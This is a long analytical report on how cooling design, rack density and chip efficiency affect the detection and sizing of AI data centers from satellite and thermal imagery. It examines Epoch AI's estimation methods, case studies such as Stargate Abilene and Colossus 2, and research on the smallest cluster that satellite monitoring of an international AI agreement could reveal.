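Warm water can save energy even when the chips are air-cooled. For an air-cooled IT load of 10 MW, Vertiv estimates that replacing standard chillers and 20 °C water with its own machine and 35 °C water lowers the cooling overhead from 15% to 8.7% of IT power. The plant still has compressors, but they run for fewer hours.

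Stargate Abilene shows that a site with dense liquid-cooled racks can still use chillers. Epoch AI saw chillers in place at the first building in late June 2025, the same month Oracle began delivering GB200 racks. The satellite-data company SynMax quotes the developer, Crusoe, as saying that air-cooled chillers release the site's heat without using water. SynMax calls the equipment dry coolers, but Crusoe's description and Epoch AI's identification of the 24-fan units both suggest that they are chillers.

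Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers are easy to confuse from above because both can be long boxes with fans on top. Cooling towers are usually easier to distinguish, though Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Counting similar boxes can give a fair idea of how much heat a site releases, but it doesn't show whether the boxes contain compressors or whether the racks use liquid cooling.

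### Air-cooled halls with few visible fans

A large air-cooled hall may have less visible equipment than a liquid-cooled one. It can draw in outside air through openings in its walls, filter it, pass it through the servers and blow it out again, instead of sending heat to machines in the yard. The fans are inside, in air handlers, and the wall openings are almost edge-on to a satellite. On hot days, the air handlers can cool the air by passing it through wet pads.

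The main example is the standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) building, which has no obvious fans outside. If it held 40,000 Trainium2 chips at about 500 watts each, its IT power would be 35 MW, including Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment. A liquid-cooled hall with the same IT power would need about ten large chillers or dry coolers outside.

Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable, and the limits of air cooling inside the rack are one reason to agree. The wall area it needs may be another. If air warms by 15 degrees as it passes through the servers, removing 83 MW of heat takes about 4,600 cubic metres of air a second. At 2.5 metres a second, that air needs 1,840 square metres of openings, equivalent to a strip 5 metres high along 370 metres of wall. The exhaust needs the same wall area again unless it leaves through the roof, where the openings are easier to see.

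At Abilene's density, the GB200 cluster would take up roughly 36,000 square metres. A square building of that size has about 760 metres of outer wall, just enough for both strips, which total 740 metres. At the density of Colossus 1, the same cluster would fit into 18,000 square metres, and a square building would have only about 540 metres of wall. A long, narrow building would have more wall, and a taller one could have higher openings. Still, the calculation suggests that watts per square metre of building limit this design as much as watts per rack, and the two do not always rise together.

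Some evidence goes against Epoch AI's expectation. Amazon designs its own chips and can keep its racks at low density, as it did with the Trainium2 racks of Project Rainier. Liquid-to-air units would also let it put some denser racks in a hall that still releases its heat as warm air.

Other evidence supports Epoch AI. According to Nvidia, the next generation of AWS data centers uses liquid cooling that the two companies developed together, with 12% more computing power and up to 46% lower energy consumption. Nvidia is a supplier, and its claim doesn't cover what the new buildings look like from outside. But once a large share of the heat is in water, the simplest way to release it is through coils with fans in the open air. If Amazon does this, as other companies have, its denser data centers will be easier to recognise from above than its present ones.

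### Rivers, heating networks and the sea

A site can do without large fan arrays if it can use a heat exchanger to transfer its heat to something other than air, such as a river, a lake or the sea. The main sign outside may then be a pump house at the water's edge. The 83 MW cluster would need about 4 cubic metres of water a second if the water warmed by 5 degrees. A buried pipe 1.6 metres wide could carry that at 2 metres a second.

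However, the site has to be near a large enough body of water, and the water it returns must not harm aquatic life. Rivers can absorb the least additional heat in summer, when they are lowest and warmest. Silt, salt and marine growth also clog or corrode heat exchangers. An operator who can't accept interruptions would need a second way to release the heat, which could mean the site needs fans after all.

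District heating pipes hot water to many buildings. If each home needs 5 kW on a cold day, 83 MW of heat could supply more than 16,000 homes. Zhang and colleagues point out that heat from hotter coolant is more useful for warming buildings and for industrial processes such as desalination. Racks that take in coolant at 45 °C might return it at 55 °C, which is warm enough for some modern heating networks. Older networks often need 70 °C or more, so the operator would have to install heat pumps, which are refrigeration machines much like chillers.

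Demand for heat also falls in summer, while the computers keep running. Unless the network has a large year-round customer, the site needs enough dry coolers or chillers for nearly its full load. An observer can still count them even if they stand idle all winter.

Putting the data center under water removes most of the building as well as the cooling plant. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) reports that a commercial project with a planned capacity of 24 MW began operating about 10 kilometres off Shanghai in May 2026. Its sealed modules take electricity directly from an offshore wind farm, and seawater in copper pipes absorbs the heat. The newspaper reports that the project uses 22.8% less electricity, more than 90% less land and no fresh water.

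A 24 MW data center on land would have about 11,000 square metres of floor if it had the same ratio of floor area to power as Schneider Electric's GB200 design. A 90% reduction would leave about 1,100 square metres. With GB200 racks, 24 MW of IT power would provide about 29,000 H100e, so the running example would need three or four such projects.

The first phase is even smaller. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool*, written before the site opened, describes 198 racks with two to four AI servers each, while a medium-sized Chinese data center on land has up to 3,000. If each rack held four servers like the DGX H100, the first phase would draw about 8 MW. The seawater runs through a radiator on the back of each rack, so air still cools the chips inside. A rack as dense as an NVL72 would probably need a different design.

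Repairs are difficult because staff can't enter a sealed module on the seabed. Microsoft left a capsule with more than 800 servers off the coast of Scotland for two years and found that fewer of them broke than on land. It attributed this partly to the nitrogen inside and the absence of people. But it has reportedly shelved the project, and it says it now has no data centers in the water.

Environmental limits could become tighter as the sites grow. Microsoft measured at most a few thousandths of a degree of warming a few metres downstream of its capsule, and the Shanghai project's developer, Hailanyun, reports less than one degree from a test in the Pearl River. Researchers have warned that the outflow could do more harm during a marine heat wave, when the sea is already warm and holds less oxygen. Other researchers found in 2024 that underwater loudspeakers playing certain sounds could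 destroy such a data center, which its owner could not easily guard.

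## How do analysts find and size a data center in images, and does density help them?

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both use satellite images to track the growth of AI data centers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, while Epoch AI publishes its method, results and corrections. Epoch AI's analysts first find a site, mostly through text, and then follow its construction in free satellite images. They count the cooling units in sharper images and use the count to calculate the site's power and computing capacity.

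### From a lead to a location

A search for one site can turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers. When a lead names only a city or county and a search of images finds nothing, its staff use AI tools to look for documents with a more exact address.

Permits are among the most useful of these documents. Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Permit applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. But local governments differ in what they put online, and operators change their plans.

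Denser racks do little to hide a site at this stage, because its generators still need a permit. More efficient chips do more to hide it, because a smaller project needs fewer generators and attracts less attention. Automated image searches could reduce analysts' dependence on leads, and researchers have tested one classifier at around 10 MW. However, the Federation of American Scientists points out that data centers are hard to distinguish systematically from other industrial sites.

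As of November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. A year earlier the estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI calculates the percentage by comparing the computing capacity at the sites it knows about with the total that chipmakers have sold.

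The other half or so is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also gives a threshold for inclusion of roughly 100 MW of planned IT power, lower outside the United States. This threshold excludes more computing as chips improve, because 100 MW can power 69,000 H100e with H100 servers but 244,000 with Vera Rubin racks.

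### Following the construction

Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, but each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. One of the main buildings at Stargate Abilene covers about 45,000 square metres and fills about 450 pixels, while a large air-cooled chiller fills less than half of one. Analysts can use the images to tell when land was cleared or a roof was completed, but not to count equipment.

The Federation of American Scientists used Sentinel-2 images, along with sharper ones from Google Earth, to check announcements about the Ajman data center. The developer, Khazna, said on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate. Khazna's April 21, 2025 claim about the steel structures looks wrong, because an image from April 3 shows that even the foundations were unfinished, though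 Khazna may have meant something else by the term.

Khazna first promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said it would finish an initial phase in December 2026. The Federation finds the later date much more realistic, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

The computers in a data center may not be running when its roof is finished, so Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days later, or later still if cooling or power equipment is missing. Its dates can still be too early. In April 2026, Oracle implied in a post that only 200 MW was operating at Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI then moved its date for 600 MW there from April 1 to late May, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

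Density has little effect on how visible the construction is, because buildings cover only a small part of a large site.

Density complicates one use of construction images. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand, and the Federation suggests estimating capacity from this layout. But a row at Microsoft's Fairwater data centers draws about 1,360 kW, while a row of ten ordinary 12 kW racks draws 120 kW. An analyst who counts rows without knowing the rack type could be wrong by a factor of ten.

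### From fans to megawatts

Analysts count fans in images with 30-centimetre pixels, so a fan 90 centimetres across spans three pixels. Epoch AI buys existing images or orders new ones from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. The Federation puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, which makes searching large areas this way expensive.

Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the ground it covers. The analysts convert the result into IT power, then multiply by the peak PUE to get facility power:

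IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, and lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Suppose an analyst counts 24 chillers of 3.5 MW each and assumes an overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.4. The chillers can remove 84 MW of heat, so the implied IT power is 76 MW and the implied facility power is 107 MW.

Google's site in Omaha provides a test of the capacity estimate. The model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or 15 MW per fan, for the seven two-fan cooling towers at one building. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute carry 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers can remove 211.7 MW of heat, within 1% of the model's estimate.

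This agreement depends on the conversion's assumption that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by only 4 °C, the same flow would carry about 150 MW of heat.

The towers' capacity is also a poor guide to the building's IT power. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of each Omaha building at 79 MW, little more than a third of the heat its towers can remove. A cooling overhead of at most 1.2 can't explain that gap. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for growth. If Epoch's estimate is right, an analyst who applied the formula to the towers alone would overestimate the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

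Product specifications show that a unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates nearly matched the actual cooling capacity in the two cases where it obtained that figure. In cases where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118% of that value. This range may understate the model's error, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment.

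Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW.

Packing the same servers into fewer racks doesn't change the number of outdoor cooling fans. Liquid cooling makes fans easier to count where it replaces designs without visible fans, such as Amazon's standard building. But it can make each cooling unit's heat output harder to infer from a photograph, because liquid-cooled racks can run on water at a wide range of temperatures. A dry cooler releases more heat when its water is hotter, without looking any different.

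### Mistaking one machine for another

Epoch AI got an estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin when it applied its cooling tower model to equipment that turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Air-cooled equipment takes up far more ground per megawatt than cooling towers, so mistaking it for towers can inflate an estimate several times over.

The result looked wrong because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. Even spread over all of the site's 1.2 million square feet of floor, it would average about 13,500 watts per square metre, nearly three times the density of Colossus 1. Comparing power with floor area will catch fewer mistakes as buildings become denser, because later designs may reach densities that are unrealistic now.

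Recognising a data center also doesn't show that it holds AI chips. Epoch AI had included five of Meta's ordinary data centers and a large tent in its estimate for Prometheus. In April 2026, after an industry expert familiar with the project corrected it, Epoch AI removed them and cut its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

Density might help analysts identify AI data centers, since a building with many cooling units for its roof area is more likely to hold AI racks. But this would be a weak clue, because Abilene's dense racks are in buildings with only half the power per square metre of Colossus 1.

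### The dispute over Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's newer data center in Memphis, was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later, Epoch AI posted that the site was running but would probably not reach 1 GW until May. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Epoch AI said the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. The same cooling equipment can release more heat in cold air. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling capacity visible in the image at 350 MW.

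At 2.09 kW of IT power each, 550,000 GPUs would draw 1,150 MW, more than three times the cooling capacity. Even if the model had underestimated every unit's capacity by a factor of two, the site could have removed only 700 MW of heat. The power supply was also too small. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* put the site's generating capacity that January at 0.4 GW.

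Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes how the site grew before and after the dispute:

| Date | Visible progress | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for 200 MW | – | – |
| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected, batteries in place | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| April 2026 | First array of large air-cooled condensers complete | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e |
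| June 2026 | Roof of a third building half complete | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |

The entry for January 2026 still gives 239 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1 GW of facility power corresponds to 714 MW of IT power. The site passed that level between the April and June entries, which is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of May. If Musk meant IT power, the site was still slightly short of 1 GW in June.

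The IT power in the table comes from a company filing as well as the images. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, filed a document that listed the clusters as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more with over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean server power. Multiplying the running totals of 210, 430 and 830 MW by 1.14 gives the figures in the table.

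Images supplied the dates and a separate check on the size. In June, the cooling equipment suggested an IT power of about 850 MW and the power plant about 900 MW, 10% and 5% below the figure based on the filing. So counting the machines worked well at Colossus 2, although Epoch AI had the company's own figures to compare with its counts.

Epoch AI's estimates are also close to a company-wide figure. SpaceX gave its total capacity as 1.4 GW in its second-quarter results, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for the two Colossus sites in June add up to 1,286 MW of IT power, though SpaceX may count power differently.

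Colossus 2 may have grown since. Musk said in September that 550,000 GPUs were working there, eight months after his original claim. Epoch AI's ranking of November 6 still lists 946 MW. An undated Epoch AI page, which may be a later update, lists 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e.

### Checking against substations and turbines

The Federation of American Scientists' second case study is Colossus 1, where it could compare the substations with the utility's records. In July 2024 the utility published an annotated image showing an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. An October 2025 image shows a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so the Federation inferred that it was also about 150 MW. This is supported by the utility's announcement in May 2025 that 150 MW was already being supplied and another 150 MW would come from a new substation.

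Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation. The substations allowed a narrower estimate, but only because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation next to the same building. Rack density doesn't affect estimates based on substations.

Gas turbines are easier to count than chillers because they are larger. Photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1 by April 2025, where the Federation says permits covered 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

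A similar dispute followed at Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI generates power for Colossus 2. Campaign groups that sued the company in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines on the site. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. A turbine count doesn't show how much power the computers draw, because some turbines may be spares.

### The same fans can serve more computing

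The last step, from power to computing capacity, depends on the chips. The 24 chillers in the earlier example implied an IT power of 76 MW. The table shows what that power could run.

| Servers | IT power per H100e | Computing capacity at 76 MW |
|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 1.45 kW | 53,000 H100e |
| GB200 NVL72 | 0.83 kW | 92,000 H100e |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 0.41 kW | 186,000 H100e |

The choice of chip changes the answer by a factor of 3.5, while most of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. A more accurate count of the fans would therefore improve the estimate very little if the analyst doesn't know which chip is used.

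The two Colossus sites show this effect. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1, which has mostly older chips, at 276,000 H100e and 340 MW. The first phase of Colossus 2 had almost the same computing capacity, 278,000 H100e, with 239 MW. An analyst who applied Colossus 1's ratio of computing capacity to power to that phase would have estimated only 194,000 H100e.

When a company hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from estimates of which chips each company owns, and assumes that chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. It assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations for a Google site that opens in early 2026. Some of the ownership estimates rely on Epoch AI's analysis of data centers, including xAI's, so it uses only the estimates that don't, to avoid circular reasoning.

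This works for a known company whose purchases leave a record. If the owner is unknown, an analyst would have little basis for assuming a particular chip. Dates help somewhat, because a site can't have used chips that weren't yet on sale. But the owner can replace the chips later without changing anything outside.

Signs of liquid cooling could also help narrow down which chip a data center uses. If an analyst could establish that dry coolers provided nearly all the cooling in a warm climate, the servers would probably need to accept warm water, which would suggest a recent liquid-cooled design. Chillers would be weaker evidence, since they can serve air-cooled or liquid-cooled racks. Rack density is at best an indirect clue to the chip, and as chips improve, fan counts become harder to convert into estimates of computing capacity.

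### Looking for heat

An ordinary photograph shows that a site has cooling units, but not whether they are running. Thermal sensors record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which increases with temperature. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a data center is operating and what cooling equipment it has. The main difficulty with thermal images taken from orbit is the size of the pixels.

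Landsat 8 and 9, two US government satellites with free images, have thermal pixels 100 metres wide. MODIS, a NASA instrument that covers larger areas, has thermal pixels about 1 kilometre wide, which researchers sometimes process into a 500-metre grid. SatVu, a British company, offers thermal images with pixels 3.5 metres wide. The table compares these pixel sizes with the cooling plant for the GB200 cluster of 100,000 H100e, which covers about 2,300 square metres including the gaps between machines and is assumed to be on average 10 °C warmer than its surroundings.

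| Sensor | Pixel width | Share of a pixel that the plant fills | Average warming of the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, 500-metre grid | 500 m | 0.9% | 0.1 °C |
| Landsat | 100 m | 23% | 2.3 °C |
| SatVu | 3.5 m | fills about 190 pixels | 10 °C |

In Landsat images, the cooling plant blends into its surroundings, and its signal is even weaker if the plant is split across several pixels. SatVu's pixels are small enough to separate the cooling yard from the building, and a large chiller covers three or four of them.

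Most of a data center's heat does not show up even in a sharp thermal image. Satellite sensors have to measure through the whole atmosphere, so they use thermal wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent. Air that absorbs little radiation at these wavelengths also emits little, so the sensors mainly record solid surfaces such as coils, fan housings and roofs, while the warm exhaust air above them barely shows.

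To estimate heat output from a thermal image, an analyst would need to know the airflow as well as the surface temperature. A machine releasing 3.37 MW warms its exhaust air by 10 degrees if its fans move 280 cubic metres a second, but by only 8 degrees if they move 350.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that thermal images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before an announcement. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where SatVu says the image shows which substations and cooling units are under load. SatVu did not name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms' mine, which draws 700 MW, is in Rockdale.

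SatVu's picture of the bitcoin mine is good evidence that a sharp sensor can distinguish warm equipment from cold at a very large site. It doesn't show that SatVu can measure power, because the company published no comparison with the mine's electricity use. A bitcoin mine also differs from an AI cluster.

Clouds block thermal infrared, so SatVu's promise of continuous monitoring "regardless of weather" is too strong. SatVu also had no working satellite when it published the claim. Its first, HotSat-1, probably took the Rockdale image in 2023 and failed that December. Its second, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, more than two months after the claim.

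### Hot roofs and waste heat

A sunlit roof can be hotter than a cooling unit. The blogger Andy Masley says buildings are 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day. He was criticizing *The data heat island effect* (2026) by Andrea Marinoni and colleagues, which used MODIS data from 2004 to 2024. The paper reported that the surface around data centers warmed by an average of 2 °C after operations began, and that the effect reached up to 10 kilometres.

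Masley argues that the warming the satellites recorded came mostly from new roofs and paving. If these surfaces are 20 °C warmer than the grass they replaced, 25,000 square metres of them would raise the average temperature of a 500-metre pixel by 2 °C, even with the servers off.

He also calculates how much waste heat could contribute. If a 100 MW data center released all its heat into the ground within 1.6 kilometres, each square metre would receive 12.5 watts. The study reported that the surface was 1.5 °C warmer at that distance, which would take at least 15 watts per square metre to sustain. Since most of the heat rises and blows away, he estimates that 2 to 5% reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

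The energy calculation is a strong objection to waste heat as the main cause, but Masley's explanation doesn't fit the study's timing well. The average temperature jumped when the data centers began operating, and roofs and car parks are usually built before then. He suggests that the recorded opening dates may be unreliable and admits that he can't fully explain the jump. Waste heat doesn't explain a sudden jump well either, because most data centers fill with servers over months or years and should have warmed the area gradually.

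Whichever explanation of the jump is right, someone looking for data centers at this resolution may find that a new warehouse produces much the same warming as a new data center. Nighttime images would reduce the effect of the sun, although concrete and asphalt stay warm for hours after sunset.

### Does concentrated heat stand out more?

Denser racks concentrate heat indoors, but the same heat passes through the same cooling units outdoors, so the units' temperature and area need not change. The roof may be smaller, though. At Abilene's density, the GB200 cluster would have about 36,000 square metres of roof if built on a single floor. A roof that size would warm a MODIS pixel by 2.9 °C if it were 20 °C hotter than the ground. At the density of Colossus 1, the roof would be half as large and the warming would be 1.4 °C. A denser building is therefore harder to notice in a coarse daytime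 image. The white roofs common on data centers would weaken the signal in both cases.

Hotter water can also concentrate the heat outdoors, because on a 28 °C day it lets 16 dry coolers remove as much heat as nearly 40 would with cooler water. If the coolers' visible surfaces follow the water temperature and the fans run at the same speed, a sharp thermal image would show a cooler yard less than half as large, with more than twice the contrast.

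A coarse thermal image would look almost the same with 16 cooling units whose water is 18 degrees warmer than the air as with 40 units whose water is 7.5 degrees warmer, because each pixel averages the small hot area with its cooler surroundings. More efficient chips would reduce the signal because they produce less heat. A Vera Rubin cluster with the same computing capacity would have about half as many cooling units and, if their temperature stayed the same, would warm a Landsat pixel about half as much.

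These results are calculated rather than observed. Neither the Rockdale image nor the MODIS study compares sites that draw the same power at different densities, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research. HotSat-2's pixels are small enough for a direct test. It would require night images of at least two sites with equal power draw but different densities, along with their operators' records of power use at the same hour.

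## How small a cluster can satellite images still reveal?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 MW, less than 1% of the facility power at Stargate Abilene. They examined the cluster size at which each method of enforcing an international AI agreement stops working. The methods they consider are monitoring chips at known sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding undeclared sites. The first two deal with chips individually, so they become more expensive as clusters shrink but mostly keep working. Finding undeclared sites becomes much harder, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse it with.

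Organizations that track data centers concentrate on larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centers and lack clear visual signs. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that news reports and databases are less likely to cover data centers under 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of AI computing.

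These higher figures are consistent with the 10 MW limit, because an analyst with a sharp image of the right place may well recognise a 10 MW site, but first has to know where to look. The Federation puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging an area the size of Ohio (about 116,000 square kilometres) once would cost $1.7 million.

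### From 10 MW to a container

Koopmanschap and Barten compare clusters of three sizes and assume that each H100e draws 1 kW. Their figures for ordinary buildings come from a 2018 survey by the US Energy Information Administration.

| Cluster | Assumed power | Cooling equipment they expect | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above about 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
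| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of the floor space |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of buildings, with 58% of the floor space |

They judge the largest cluster to be mostly findable. At 1 MW, standard designs from Vertiv and Schneider Electric use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 MW, the whole cluster fits into a 12-metre container, and the outdoor parts of its two to six cooling units look like those of any business with air conditioning.

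### A big cooling plant on a small building

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a cluster of 10,000 H100e should stand out in satellite images because its cooling plant is unusually large for its building. The cluster needs only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers.

The percentages alone aren't strong evidence. At a rate of 3%, every million buildings of 18,500 square metres or less would include 30,000 with cooling towers. If these smaller buildings outnumber larger ones by more than 14 to 1, which is very likely, most buildings with a cooling tower are in the smaller group. That group also ranges from corner shops to sizeable hospitals, so the rate for buildings of about 2,000 square metres could be well above or below 3%.

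The size of the plant is a better clue than its presence. An office needs very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square metre, so one of 2,000 square metres would need 0.2 MW, a fiftieth of what the cluster needs. The mismatch grows with the density of the building:

plant area ÷ building area = (plant area per watt) × (watts per square metre of building)

The table applies this to 10 MW of IT power. It assumes air-cooled chillers that take up 24 square metres per megawatt, which is the figure for YORK's machine, doubled to allow for gaps.

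| Building density | Example | Building for 10 MW | Cooling plant as a share of building area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W/m² | Ajman, as announced | 10,000 m² | 2.4% |
| 2,300 W/m² | Stargate Abilene | 4,300 m² | 5.5% |
| 5,000 W/m² | Koopmanschap and Barten's cluster | 2,000 m² | 12% |
| 10,000 W/m² | Hypothetical | 1,000 m² | 24% |

For the office, the share would be about 0.2%. Denser racks can therefore make a small building more conspicuous if they raise the whole building's power density and the building houses only the cluster.

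More efficient chips shrink both the cooling plant and the building, so an analyst has less to notice, although the plant is just as oversized relative to the building. With Vera Rubin racks, 10,000 H100e need about 4 MW of IT power. At 5,000 watts per square metre, that requires a building of roughly 800 square metres with two of the YORK chillers.

The argument is weaker for cooling towers, because they are compact. Epoch AI estimates that each large fan at Google's Omaha site handles 15 MW, so a 10 MW site could in principle run on one. An operator would probably install several smaller towers in case one failed. Ten of Supermicro's 1 MW modules would cover 84 square metres, 4% of the area of a 2,000-square-metre building.

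A 10 MW site may also have no cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, which explains why small sites seldom have them. Larger sites may not have them either, because many new data centers avoid evaporating water. A 10 MW site with air-cooled chillers would have about three large machines, which would take up more ground than towers but look less distinctive.

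The same reasoning suggests that a 1 MW cluster is somewhat less ordinary than Koopmanschap and Barten conclude. At 5,000 watts per square metre, it would fit into 200 square metres, the size of a large house, while an office with the same cooling plant would have about 10,000 square metres of floor space. Buildings with central chillers in the 2018 survey are also about six times the average size. But the cluster's cooling plant might be a single box, which an analyst would have to notice among many similar boxes on larger buildings.

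### How good is the evidence for 10 MW?

Both the 10 MW level and the 2,000-square-metre building come from one source, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four below that level (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

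The four misses don't show how small a site the program can recognise. The sample contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might or might not work at 5 MW. Even for smaller sites the misses could be due to chance, since a program that recognises half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If there were ten, a program that misses a quarter of large data centers would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of finding them all. If there were 100, a perfect score would be good evidence that the true miss rate is below about 3%.

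They also don't report how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers, which matters when searching many buildings. Suppose it checks a million buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers, and finds all of those. If it wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and only one flagged building in 11 is a data center. If it wrongly flags 0.01%, it produces only about 100 false alarms.

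Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their level rests on a single analysis. They think this is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research doesn't reflect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

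Aircraft and drones can photograph the sides of a building and details a few centimetres across, which would help with smaller clusters. However, they still show only the outside, and they need access to the airspace. Satellites need no permission from the country below, so Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming the findings with other evidence.

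### What 10 MW can run

A facility power of 10 MW is enough for 10,000 H100e only with some chips. DGX H100 servers draw 1.28 kW per chip before cooling and other equipment. With those included, 10,000 H100 chips would need 17 to 20 MW of facility power. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1 kW per H100e is therefore too low for H100 clusters, but it is about right for GB200 racks at a peak PUE of 1.2.

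For any chip, the computing capacity of a 10 MW site is

H100e = 10,000 kW ÷ (IT power per H100e in kW × peak PUE).

To convert this into training, suppose the cluster works on one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend part of that time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their peak speed. Each H100e then performs

1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.8 × 10²¹ operations.

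The table gives the results for peak PUEs of 1.4 and 1.2. Its last row uses the average efficiency that Epoch AI projects for the whole Omaha site in 2028.

| Chips | IT power per H100e | Capacity on 10 MW | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 1.45 kW | 4,900–5,700 H100e | 3.4–3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| GB200 NVL72 | 0.83 kW | 8,600–10,000 H100e | 5.9–6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 0.41 kW | 17,400–20,300 H100e | 1.2–1.4 × 10²⁶ |
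| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 16,300–19,100 H100e | 1.1–1.3 × 10²⁶ |

If Clymer's 10 MW refers to IT power instead of facility power, the capacities are 20 to 40% higher.

A cluster with the same computing power can fall below the detection limit when its owner switches to newer chips. With Vera Rubin racks, 10,000 H100e needs 4.9 to 5.7 MW of facility power, a range in which Clymer's sample had no sites. One Vera Rubin rack provides about 640 H100e, so 1,000 H100e takes less than two racks and 100 H100e takes about a sixth of one.

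Vera Rubin has no advantage over GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic. With 10 MW of power, racks of either type provide about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for H100 servers. By that measure, the newest racks have not reduced the size of cluster that satellites can reveal.

### Compared with the largest AI systems

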